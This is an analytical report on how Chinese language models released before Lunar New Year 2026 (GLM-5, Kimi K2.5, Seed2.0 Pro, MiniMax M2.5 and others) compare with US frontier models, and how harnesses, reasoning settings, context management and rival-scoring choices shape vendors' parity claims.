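# How China's Lunar New Year 2026 AI models scored against US frontier models

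## The models compared and how test scores are made

In the three weeks before the Lunar New Year on 17 February 2026, the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), MiniMax, ByteDance, Alibaba and StepFun released new large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code. Several of them published test results and made parity claims, stating that their model equalled or beat a named US rival, usually OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These claims rest mostly on vendor scores, meaning that the company that built the model also ran the test and published the result. Independent scores come from organisations that had no part in building the model.

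The releases were crowded together partly because of a rumour that DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in January 2025, would release its next model, V4, before the holiday. According to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026), no competing lab could risk waiting and having V4 make its work irrelevant. V4 did not appear in time. A mid-February news report on the World Internet Conference's site mentions only that DeepSeek was quietly testing a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The window grew from 128,000 tokens to one million, where a token is a word or part of one.

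### The Chinese releases

| Model | Developer | Release (2026) | Parameters, total / active | Weights | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January | 1.04 trillion / 32 billion | open | text, image, video |
| Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | February | 196 billion / 11 billion | open | text |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 11 February | 744 billion / 40 billion | open | text |
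| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | 12 February | 229 billion / 10 billion | open | text |
| Seed2.0 (Doubao 2.0) | ByteDance | 14 February | not given at launch | closed | text, image, video |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | 16 February | 397 billion / 17 billion | open | text, image, video |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. With open weights, anyone can download those numbers and run the model if they have enough memory. The five models of known size all use a design called mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through only a few of the network's many small sub-networks, or experts. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains that MiniMax's router picks 8 of 256 experts. A model's total parameter count therefore determines how much memory it needs, while its active count, the number of parameters used for each token, determines how much computing each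 token takes. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) puts the memory for GLM-5's weights at about 1,490 gigabytes in their original precision, far more than any desktop machine has.

Most of the dates are easy to confirm. The product page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* gives 27 January, and Caixin's *Moonshot AI Gets More Into Agents With New Model* (2026) gives the same date for the announcement. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* lists 12 February as the date the model appeared on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) is dated 14 February, and Alibaba announced Qwen3.5 on 16 February. StepFun's technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), is from February.

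GLM-5 is the only model whose release date is not clear-cut. An anonymous model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, on 6 February, and users soon guessed that Zhipu had made it. A Hugging Face article, *GLM-5*, gives 11 February as the official release date, and Artificial Analysis published its review that day. The report on the World Internet Conference's site states that Pony Alpha's identity was revealed on Thursday, which was the 12th. The 11 February date is better supported.

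Seed2.0 and Qwen3.5 each refer to more than one model. Seed2.0 comes in Pro, Lite and Mini sizes plus a coding version, and ByteDance offers them through its own apps and an API, which lets customers' software call the model. The comparisons with the US flagships use Pro. Alibaba launched a proprietary Qwen3.5 model alongside the open one, as Willison (2026) noted the next day in *Qwen3.5*.

### The US rivals and their successors

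| Model in most Chinese tables | Developer | Release | Newer model | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, by the 11th |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026, as a preview |

All six US models are closed, and their developers publish no parameter counts. They accept images as well as text, while GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Step 3.5 Flash do not accept images.

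The US models in the left-hand column were at most three months old but were already being replaced. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), opens with a chart comparing the model with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On the day GLM-5 was released, Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, ranked the newer Claude Opus 4.6 above it on office tasks. The Hugging Face article noted at the time that Z.ai had compared GLM-5 with neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. ByteDance launched three days after Z.ai, and the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) still uses GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for comparison. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro the same month. *Bowerbird* (2026), a later paper on visual coding, dates the new model's card to February 2026.

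Some of the comparisons with older US models have innocent explanations. Running a rival through dozens of tests takes time, and Moonshot published its table before the newer US models began to appear. But MiniMax, which launched one day after Z.ai, did compare its model with Opus 4.6, so including the newer model was possible by then. GPT-5.3-Codex is a special case because it is a coding model and did not replace GPT-5.2 for general work. A claim in mid-February to match Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore be true, but Opus 4.5 was by then one version behind Anthropic's best model.

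### From a model to a score

A model's test score depends on the testers' choice of tasks, software around the model, amount of reasoning, number of tries and marking method. Each choice can change the score by more than the gap between two rival models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model passes a task if its change to the code makes the project's own tests succeed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of jobs that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Two companies that report a Terminal-Bench 2.0 score may not have used the same tasks or conditions. ByteDance left out three tasks because of network restrictions and security concerns, and it also screened its agent benchmarks for faulty cases, such as those whose reference solution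 failed its own check. MiniMax corrected the set-up files of some problems, gave every task an 8-core machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and a two-hour limit, and reran a task if the final response was empty. These changes are all reasonable, but most of them would tend to raise the score.

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, runs the commands, returns the output and controls when the run stops. A model that works this way, using tools to complete a task in many steps, is called an agent. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Moonshot used Terminus-2, the benchmark's default harness; MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code; and ByteDance used an internal framework.

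MiniMax measured how much the harness affects scores by running M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified in three of them. The model scored 80.2% with Claude Code, 79.7% with Droid and 76.1% with OpenCode, a spread of about four points. In MiniMax's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 also scored three points lower with OpenCode than with Droid, so the effect isn't limited to M2.5. Comparing two models in the same harness is therefore more reliable than comparing headline scores from different companies.

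Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much reasoning a model produces before it answers. GPT-5.2 has five levels, from none to extra high (xhigh), according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. Moonshot, Z.ai and StepFun compared their models with GPT-5.2 at xhigh, while ByteDance used high, so the "GPT-5.2" column doesn't refer to the same setting in every table.

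More reasoning does not always raise scores. Moonshot AI says in the footnotes to its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, that its highest SWE-bench scores came with thinking mode switched off. It evidently tried more than one setting and reported the better one. This is common practice, but picking the best of several noisy results raises the published score a little.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, and pass@5 is the share it solves in at least one of five. If a model had a 40% chance on every task and each attempt were independent, its pass@5 would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If it always solved the same 40% of tasks and never the others, its pass@5 would stay at 40%. Real models fall somewhere between, so nobody can convert one figure into the other without the raw results. ByteDance reports its score on a set of 200 competition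 theorems at pass@8, which is of little use for comparison with pass@1 scores.

Moonshot averaged its coding test scores over five runs, and MiniMax averaged its SWE-bench scores over four. The average of several runs is still a pass@1 score, but it varies less than the score from a single run.

Marking is simple when a test has an answer key or a program can check the result. Slide decks and financial analyses have no answer key, so testers often use a judge model, a second AI model that grades the work. In MiniMax's internal office benchmark, a judge model compares two models' complete records of the same job and declares a win, a tie or a loss. Judge models can be biased, for example towards longer answers or a style like their own. Outsiders can check little when a company writes the tasks and picks the judge for a test of its own model.

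A lab comparing its model with rivals must also decide where the rivals' scores come from and how to count failed responses. Moonshot used published scores where they existed, ran the remaining tests itself and marked those results with an asterisk. On agent tests, ByteDance used the higher of the official score and its own measurement, to avoid understating competitors' performance. In Moonshot's image tests, GPT-5.2 returned nothing about 10% of the time, even after three retries, and Moonshot counted those cases as wrong. Under that rule, a model that would have answered 80% of the questions correctly scores 72% if a random 10% of its responses fail. Moonshot warned that the scores probably understate GPT-5.2's performance.

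### Chance error, contamination and ratings

Even with every setting fixed, a score contains luck. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For a pass rate p on n tasks it is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. If a model solves 80% of them, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Statisticians usually allow two standard errors either way, so the result is compatible with an underlying rate of about 76% to 84%. The standard error is much larger on small tests. AIME, an American mathematics competition that appears in nearly every vendor's table, has 30 problems a year, so at a pass rate of 95% the standard error is 4 points.

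If two models each score near 80% on separate sets of 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5 points. On a benchmark, both models attempt the same tasks, so only the tasks that one solves and the other fails affect the difference, which makes its standard error smaller. If two models have equal scores but different results on 60 of the 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √60 / 500, or about 1.5 points. A one-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is smaller than either standard error of the difference, so it is too small to show that one model is better.

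Moonshot averaged its AIME results over 32 runs, which removes nearly all the luck of a single run, so the formula above overstates the error. The remaining error comes from which problems happened to be in the competition, and more runs can't reduce it because the test still has only 30 problems.

The standard error does not account for contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers were in the model's training data, so that a correct answer may come from memory. Coding benchmarks are especially exposed because their problems and the human-written fixes are on public websites. MiniMax built training tasks for its M2 series by collecting code changes from public GitHub projects on a large scale, along with the tests that check them. SWE-bench uses the same kind of material. Training on similar tasks is legitimate, but training on the exact changes that the benchmark uses as answers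 would be contamination, and an outsider cannot easily tell from a score which one happened. Agents with a web browser bring a related risk, because they can look up the answer during the test. Moonshot blocked access to Hugging Face for that reason when it ran Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

Some tests produce no pass rate at all. When people or judge models choose the better of two answers, the organisers usually turn the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. For a model rated d points above its opponent,

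expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a gap of 50 points, the higher-rated model should win about 57% of the contests, because 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)) = 1/1.75 ≈ 0.57. A gap of 10 points gives 51%, a difference hardly anyone would notice in use. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, and 200 points gives 76%.

The difference between two ratings is meaningful only if both come from the same system. GLM-5 had a rating of 1452 on LMArena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1412 on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' test of office work. The 40-point difference is meaningless because the two systems use different opponents, tasks and judging.

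## What the Chinese developers claimed in their own tables

Z.ai made the plainest parity claim. Its technical report, *GLM-5*, puts the model's average over eight benchmarks above Gemini 3 Pro's and calls it "comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (xhigh)". The benchmarks cover answering expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam), fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified and its Multilingual version), working in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0), searching the web (BrowseComp), using outside tools (MCP-Atlas and τ²-Bench) and running a simulated vending business (Vending-Bench 2). Later in the report, Z.ai writes only of "narrowing the gap" to proprietary models such as Claude Opus 4.5. The company's own numbers give some support to both descriptions.

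Moonshot AI claims more in the abstract of its Kimi K2.5 paper than its table supports. It credits the model with "state-of-the-art results" in coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks, but on each of the nine coding benchmarks in the table, at least one of the three US models beats K2.5. In the introduction, Moonshot narrows the coding claim to turning images or video into code and to software engineering "in our internal evaluations", which outsiders can't check. The claim worth testing is in the results section, where Moonshot calls K2.5 "competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2" on software engineering and better than Gemini 3 Pro. The claim to lead in web search has firmer support, since K2.5 has the top score on three search benchmarks, DeepSearchQA, FinSearchComp and Seal-0.

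The *Seed2.0 Model Card* says ByteDance's model performs "on par with leading international frontier models" on standard benchmarks, though the preceding paragraph says the series still has gaps with them. In its launch post, ByteDance Seed calls Seed2.0 Pro's overall performance in science "on par with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2". On the model card's eight science benchmarks, Seed2.0 Pro wins four and loses four against both GPT-5.2 and Gemini, but the individual gaps are large in both directions. Gemini leads Seed2.0 Pro 72.1% to 36.0% on short factual questions, while Seed2.0 Pro leads Gemini 57.7% to 37.9% on health questions.

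Press coverage tended to state the claim more strongly than ByteDance had. The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models* opened with the claim that the models match Western ones on benchmarks, and only later listed the weaknesses the company had named.

According to Recode China AI, Alibaba made the narrower claim that Qwen3.5-Plus, its 397-billion-parameter model, performed comparably to Gemini 3 Pro at a fraction of the price. The claim isn't tied to a benchmark, so no single score can confirm or refute it. Recode itself thought Qwen3.5-Plus was not the strongest open model at the time.

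Recode China AI reports that MiniMax M2.5 had top results on several coding benchmarks and a win rate of about 59% against peer models in office work. MiniMax's headline score is 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, between Claude Opus 4.5 (80.9%) and GPT-5.2 (80.0%). MiniMax's own scores changed by four points when it changed the harness, so the 80.2% is good evidence that M2.5 is close to both models on this test but doesn't show which of the three is best.

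### The scores side by side

The next table shows developer-reported scores for the three Chinese models with the most complete published tables. Where the Chinese developers list different scores for the same US model, the table shows the lowest and highest.

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | Seed2.0 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
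| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.3 | 73.0 | 71.7 | 74.0–77.5 | 68.8–72.0 | 65.0–72.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | – | 50.7 | 46.9 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 49.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Terminus-2) | 56.2 | 50.8 | 55.8 | 59.3–60.2 | 54.0–62.4 | 54.2–56.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest programming) | – | 85.0 | 87.8 | 82.2–84.8 | 87.7 | 87.4–90.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions, no tools | 30.5 | 31.5 | 32.4 | 23.7–28.4 | 29.9–35.4 | 33.3–38.4 |
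| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | 50.4 (text) | 50.2 (all) | 54.2 (text) | 43.2–43.4 | 45.5 | 45.8–46.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 86.0 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 86.9–87.0 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 82.5 | 81.8 | 89.3 | 72.6–78.5 | 86.3–86.6 | 83.1–83.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | – | 36.9 | 36.0 | 44.1–48.6 | 36.8–38.9 | 72.1 |
| BrowseComp, best single-agent score | 75.9 | 74.9 | 77.3 | 57.8–67.8 | 65.8–77.9 | 59.2 |
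| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | – | 78.5 | 78.2 | 70.8–74.0 | 79.5 | 81.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the three developers list the same scores for all three US models. They must have copied published figures rather than run the test themselves, because separate runs would have given slightly different results. Where they did test a rival themselves, their scores differ, sometimes by more than the gap between the rival and their own model. GPT-5.2 scores 54.0% on Terminal-Bench in Z.ai's and Moonshot's tables but 62.4% in ByteDance's. GLM-5 and Seed2.0 Pro both score above the first figure and clearly below the second.

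The Chinese models trail Claude most consistently on coding. *GLM-5* shows Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Z.ai's model on all five coding rows, if the uncorrected Terminal-Bench scores are used, but behind it on six of the eight reasoning rows. The pattern reverses against GPT-5.2, with GLM-5 leading on two of the three coding tests for which GPT-5.2 has a score and trailing on five of the seven reasoning tests. The claim that GLM-5 is better than Gemini 3 Pro holds on all four coding comparisons but only half of the reasoning ones. With results this mixed, an average depends heavily on which tests it includes.

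Seed2.0 Pro's results follow a similar pattern but vary more. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* shows it scoring below Claude Opus 4.5 on eleven of twelve coding-agent benchmarks and half a point above it on the other, a spreadsheet test. But it ranks first on seven of eleven search and research benchmarks, and its 89.3% on olympiad mathematics is higher than GPT-5.2's score. On GPQA Diamond, all three Chinese models in the table score 3 to 6.5 points below GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

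ByteDance's strongest results are on images. Of the 52 image benchmarks in its model card, Seed2.0 Pro beats every US model listed on 31 and ties for first on two. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also did well on images, though less decisively. The DeepLearning.AI article *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* counts nine first places for the model on 17 image and video benchmarks. The longer table in the technical report has 21 such rows, with nine outright wins and one tie.

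The prose around these tables is less reliable than the tables, and summaries based on it will repeat its errors. Moonshot AI describes K2.5 as "substantially ahead" on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, but K2.5 ties GPT-5.2 at 9% and, with tools, scores 11% to Gemini's 12%. ByteDance makes several similar errors in its card. It claims that Seed2.0 Pro leads on HealthBench, but Seed2.0 Pro scores 57.7% and GPT-5.2 scores 63.3%. It also praises "distinctive gains" on SWE-Evo, a test of upgrading software from release notes, where Seed2.0 Pro has the lowest score of the five models listed.

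### How GLM-5's settings moved its scores

Z.ai documented its test settings in unusual detail, partly in the paper *GLM-5* and partly in the footnotes to the GLM-5 model card. These details let readers see how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the set-up. Three of the settings matter for the parity claim.

Z.ai ran GLM-5 on only the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam because the model can't read the images in the others. With tools, GLM-5 scored 50.4%. Z.ai lists this beside 43.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 45.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 45.5% for GPT-5.2, all measured on the full exam. Z.ai marked those three figures with an asterisk, but a reader who skips the footnote will think all four models answered the same questions.

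The size of the effect can be worked out from Moonshot's results, because Moonshot AI published all three numbers for K2.5: 51.8% on text questions, 39.8% on image questions and 50.2% overall. If w is the share of image questions, then

50.2 = 51.8 × (1 − w) + 39.8 × w

which gives w = 1.6 / 12 ≈ 0.13. So images make up roughly one question in seven or eight, and dropping them raised K2.5's score by 1.6 points. If Gemini had the same 12-point difference between text and image questions, its text-only score would be about 47.4%, and GLM-5's lead would shrink from 4.6 points to 3. For the lead to disappear, Gemini would have to have got only about 16% of the image questions right, which is hard to believe of a model that does well on other image tests.

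The correction could also go the other way. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.8% on the full exam in Moonshot's table and 28.4% on the text questions in Z.ai's. Either the text questions aren't easier for every model, or differences between the two companies' runs outweigh the effect of using only text questions. In either case, the mismatch inflates GLM-5's score by a point or two at most, which doesn't explain its lead. The no-tools row, which uses text questions for every model, weakens the parity claim because GLM-5 scored 30.5%, ahead of Claude but well behind GPT-5.2's 35.4% and Gemini's 37.2%.

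GLM-5 scored 56.2% on the standard version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the Terminus-2 harness. Z.ai then rewrote some task instructions that it considered ambiguous, and the score rose to 60.7%. With Claude Code as the harness, the rewritten instructions raised the score from 56.2% to 61.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.3% with Terminus-2 and 57.9% with Claude Code, both on the original instructions. Z.ai concluded from these numbers that GLM-5 does better than Claude when the instructions are clear.

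That conclusion doesn't follow, because clearer instructions would help any model that had misread the old ones, and Z.ai gave no corrected score for a rival. If Claude gained the same 4.5 points with Terminus-2, it would reach 63.8% and keep its lead of about three points. It might gain less if it had already interpreted the ambiguous tasks correctly. Z.ai published the corrected tasks, so anyone with access to the models can test this. On the version that both models took, Claude scored higher in both harnesses.

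Time limits also matter on this test. Z.ai allowed two hours per task with Terminus-2 but removed the limit with Claude Code, citing generation speed. That is sensible if the aim is to measure ability rather than server speed, but the score then leaves out failures that a user with a deadline would see from a slow model.

Changing the harness affected models differently in Z.ai's table. The company's previous model, GLM-4.7, scored 41.0% with Terminus-2 and 32.8% with Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3% with Terminus-2 and 46.4% with Claude Code. No fixed correction factor can therefore convert scores from one harness to the other. GLM-5 scored 56.2% with both, which suggests that its result doesn't depend on a lucky pairing with one harness.

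**BrowseComp.** Here the set-up moved the score most. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and an agent may search and open pages for a long time before it can answer. Everything it reads goes into its context, and Z.ai found that accuracy fell substantially once the context grew beyond about 100,000 tokens. The company tried three ways of handling this with the same model:

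- With the full history left in place, GLM-5 scored 55.3%.
- With only the five most recent rounds kept in full, it scored 62.0%. The software replaced older search results and pages with a short note that the text had been omitted, and left the model's own reasoning and actions alone.
- With a combined method it scored 75.9%. The software trimmed old results as before, and whenever the context still passed 32,000 tokens it threw away the whole record of searches and let the model start afresh.

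Trimming raises GLM-5's score by 20.6 points, to 75.9%, without changing the model's parameters. This is legitimate, since a customer can build the same trimming into an agent, but the 75.9% is a score for GLM-5 combined with a particular piece of software.

Comparison becomes a problem when the rivals' scores come from different software. Z.ai's table has two BrowseComp rows, one with context management and one without. GLM-5 scores 62.0% in the row without it, but according to a footnote in the model card *GLM-5*, even that run kept only the last five turns in detail. Moonshot's 60.6% for K2.5, in the same row, used no such technique. Without it, GLM-5 scored 55.3%, which turns its 1.4-point lead over K2.5 into a 5.3-point deficit.

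Z.ai also gives conflicting descriptions of the method behind the 75.9%. In the search-agent section of *GLM-5*, it attributes the score to the combined method. In the evaluation chapter and the model card, it describes the setting as simply discarding the whole history, "the same" as DeepSeek and Moonshot had done. If the first description is right, GLM-5 scored one point above K2.5's 74.9% with a more elaborate method than K2.5 used.

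Whether GPT-5.2 or GLM-5 leads depends on whether GPT-5.2's score was achieved with context management. Z.ai and Moonshot both list that score as 65.8%, but Z.ai puts it in the row with context management and Moonshot puts it in the row without. If Z.ai is right, GLM-5 leads by ten points, with 75.9%. If Moonshot is right, the score should be compared with GLM-5's 55.3%, and GPT-5.2 leads by ten and a half points. The sources also disagree on Claude Opus 4.5's score with context management. Z.ai's report and Moonshot's give 57.8%, while Z.ai's model card and ByteDance's table give 67.8%, which looks like a one-digit misprint. GLM-5's 75.9% is higher than both figures.

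Z.ai found that BrowseComp scores depended on which model judged the answers and what instructions it was given, and that open-weight judges could be biased in one direction. It chose OpenAI's o3-mini with OpenAI's official instructions because that combination agreed best with human markers.

By contrast, Z.ai handled the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas as it ideally would have handled the whole table. It reran every model on the same 500 public tasks and raised the time limit for all models from four minutes to ten so that slow connections would not count as failures. GPT-5.2 scored 68.0%, GLM-5 67.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 66.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 65.2%. With 500 tasks, the standard error of each score is about two points, so the four models are effectively tied. A small concern is that Z.ai used Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models being tested, as the judge.

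These settings change the average behind the headline claim, though perhaps less than a sceptic would expect. Vending-Bench is scored in dollars, so the averages below cover only the seven benchmarks scored in percentages. They use the exam with tools, the uncorrected Terminal-Bench with Terminus-2, and BrowseComp with context management.

| Average of Z.ai's listed scores | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
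|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven benchmarks | 70.2 | 68.0 or 69.4 | 67.3 | 65.4 |
| Without Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp | 73.0 | 74.9 | 71.9 | 70.5 |

The two values for Claude come from the two BrowseComp figures. GLM-5 scores highest across all seven benchmarks. Without the two benchmarks where the set-ups clearly differ, it falls two points behind Claude and stays slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini. GLM-5 is "comparable" to the US models either way, but its lead over Claude depends on including those two benchmarks.

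### How the developers scored their rivals

A company that tests its competitors' models has no commercial reason to get the best possible scores from them. ByteDance partly corrects for this on agent benchmarks by crediting each rival model with the higher of its official score and ByteDance's own measurement.

Taking the higher of two scores favours the rivals even when both measurements are sound. Suppose the two scores have the same true value and independent chance errors with standard error σ. The higher one then exceeds the true value by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, on average. With σ = 1.5 points, a rival gains about 0.8 points, while Seed2.0 Pro, with only one measurement, gains nothing. The handicap is small, and ByteDance deserves credit for accepting it.

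The effect is much larger when the two measurements used different set-ups. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* gives some scores with a second figure in brackets, from a run under what ByteDance calls aligned settings. On BrowseComp, GPT-5.2 has 77.9%, with 65.3% in brackets. Seed2.0 Pro's 77.3% is 0.6 points below the first figure and 12 points above the second. On DeepSearchQA, another search test, Claude Opus 4.5 has 76.1%, with 41.6% in brackets, compared with 77.4% for Seed2.0 Pro. ByteDance printed both figures, although the bracketed ones alone would have shown Seed2.0 Pro well ahead on both tests.

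In its effort to be fair, ByteDance seems to have given GPT-5.2 the 77.9% BrowseComp score of GPT-5.2 Pro, a more powerful version. Moonshot AI's results, published two weeks earlier, list 65.8% for GPT-5.2 and 77.9% for GPT-5.2 Pro. ByteDance's own measurement of GPT-5.2 is within a point of 65.8%.

Some of ByteDance's "official" scores for Claude also appear to be Moonshot's internal measurements. ByteDance's figures for DeepSearchQA (76.1%), WideSearch (76.2%), FinSearchComp (66.2%) and Seal-0 (47.7%) match Moonshot's to the decimal, and Moonshot marks all four with an asterisk to show that it measured them itself. Four exact matches are unlikely to be chance, so the two tables are probably not separate evidence of how well Claude searches.

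ByteDance's aligned runs gave Claude lower scores on two of those four tests, which shows how much a score depends on who runs the test. The same is true of the image tests, where Moonshot measured 16 of the 21 scores it lists for Claude. On SimpleVQA, a set of factual questions about pictures, Moonshot got 69.7% from Claude Opus 4.5, while ByteDance lists 57.9%. K2.5 scored 71.2% and Seed2.0 Pro 71.4%, so K2.5 leads Claude by 1.5 points in Moonshot's table and Seed2.0 Pro leads it by 13.5 points in ByteDance's.

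Some of Moonshot's scores for rival models are so low that a faulty set-up is the most likely explanation. It lists Gemini 3 Pro at 57.2% on InfoVQA, a test of reading infographics, where Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL scores 89.5%. Yet Gemini has 90.3% on OCRBench, which also tests reading text in images. On OSWorld-Verified, in which a model operates a computer through its screen, Moonshot reports 8.6% for GPT-5.2 and 20.7% for Gemini, against 63.3% for K2.5 and 66.3% for Claude. Differences of that size usually mean that the model and the test software failed to work together. Only the comparison with Claude is informative on this test, and K2.5 is three points behind.

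ByteDance's generous rule covered only agent benchmarks. On ordinary question-and-answer tests, ByteDance often lists lower scores for rival models than other Chinese developers do. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Gemini 3 Pro scores 33.3% in ByteDance's table, 37.2% in Z.ai's and 38.4% in Moonshot's. Seed2.0 Pro scores 32.4%, about one point below the lowest of those figures and six points below the highest. GPT-5.2 scores 29.9% in ByteDance's table and 35.4% in Z.ai's. Part of that difference may be due to effort settings, since ByteDance ran the model at high and Z.ai used xhigh. Effort settings don't explain the similar difference for Claude, which scores 23.7% in ByteDance's table and 28.4% in Z.ai's.

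ByteDance's scores with tools have the same mismatch as Z.ai's, but ByteDance doesn't mark it. The row is labelled as text questions, yet the scores for GPT-5.2 (45.5%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (43.2%) match those Moonshot lists for the full exam. Seed2.0 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by almost nine points, which is too much for the choice of questions alone to explain.

On LiveCodeBench, ByteDance Seed reports a tie between Seed2.0 Pro, at 87.8%, and GPT-5.2 at high effort, at 87.7%. The *Seed2.0* results page lists GPT-5.2 next to GPT-5 mini, a much smaller model that scored 62.6%. Anyone who mistakes that score for GPT-5.2's will see a 25-point win for Seed2.0 Pro. The model card puts the large and small models in separate tables, which confirms that the 62.6% belongs to GPT-5 mini. Such a low score would also be implausible for GPT-5.2, since Moonshot lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 82.2% and Gemini 3 Pro at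 87.4% on the same test.

ByteDance's tables list some benchmarks twice, which shows how much the reported results for its own model can vary. Seed2.0 Pro scores 48.5% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, among the coding agent results and 52.1% among the science results. On FrontierSci-research, it scores 25.0% in one table, equal to GPT-5.2, and 23.3% in another. The rivals' scores on these two tests are the same in both places. The differences may come from a second run or another setting. The 3.6-point difference on SciCode is slightly larger than the 3.5 points by which Seed2.0 Pro trails GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

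Moonshot adds to the problem with Agent Swarm, a mode in which one copy of K2.5 splits a task into parts and starts further copies to work on them in parallel. Each copy has its own context and returns only its findings to the first. On BrowseComp this raised K2.5 from 60.6% for a plain single agent to 78.4%, just above GPT-5.2 Pro's 77.9%, and on WideSearch from 72.7% to 79.0%, above Claude's 76.2%. Moonshot lists no team results for the rival models, however, and *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* points out that it did not disclose how much extra processing the team needed. Agent Swarm may well be a useful product feature, but its scores are weak evidence that K2.5 equals GPT-5.2 Pro, and the single-agent figures are the ones to use.

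### What the developers conceded

Of the Chinese developers, Moonshot AI conceded the least. Its table shows where K2.5 trails, but the accompanying text tends to present those results as strengths. For example, Moonshot cites K2.5's 36.9% on SimpleQA Verified as a sign of "remarkable" knowledge, though Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly twice that and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 44.1%.

ByteDance was franker in the introduction to its *Seed2.0 Model Card*, which acknowledges "considerable gaps with Claude" in coding and gives two tests as examples. On SWE-Evo, Seed2.0 Pro scores 8.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 27.1%. On NL2Repo-Bench, where a model has to build a complete software project from a written description, Seed2.0 Pro scores 27.9 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 43.2. GPT-5.2 scores 49.3 on the second test, so Seed2.0 Pro trails it too in building whole projects. The introduction doesn't mention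 this, though the card later describes generating a whole repository as a priority for further work.

The second gap ByteDance names is with Gemini in long-tail knowledge, meaning facts that few texts mention. It gives two examples. On SuperGPQA, which has questions from many specialist fields, Seed2.0 Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 73.8%. On SimpleQA Verified, Seed2.0 Pro trailed by 36 points. The launch post also cited SuperGPQA, but to show Seed2.0 Pro 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.2.

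A third weakness appears in ByteDance's numbers but not in that introduction. The Decoder noticed that Seed2.0 does worse than its Western competitors at avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). On FactScore, which checks the individual factual statements in a longer text, Seed2.0 Pro scored 71.2%, while the three US flagships scored between 91.1% and 92.6%. ByteDance calls the model's robustness against hallucination "competitive". The gap of about twenty points is one of the largest in the card, and it matters to anyone who uses the model to look things up.

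Seed2.0 Pro is also weak on long inputs. On MRCR, which requires a model to find several similar items in a very long conversation, it scores 54.0% to GPT-5.2's 89.4%. ByteDance acknowledges the gap and argues that it has little effect on users. It gives no evidence for that, and in the same model card it describes long documents as a central part of what its business customers send.

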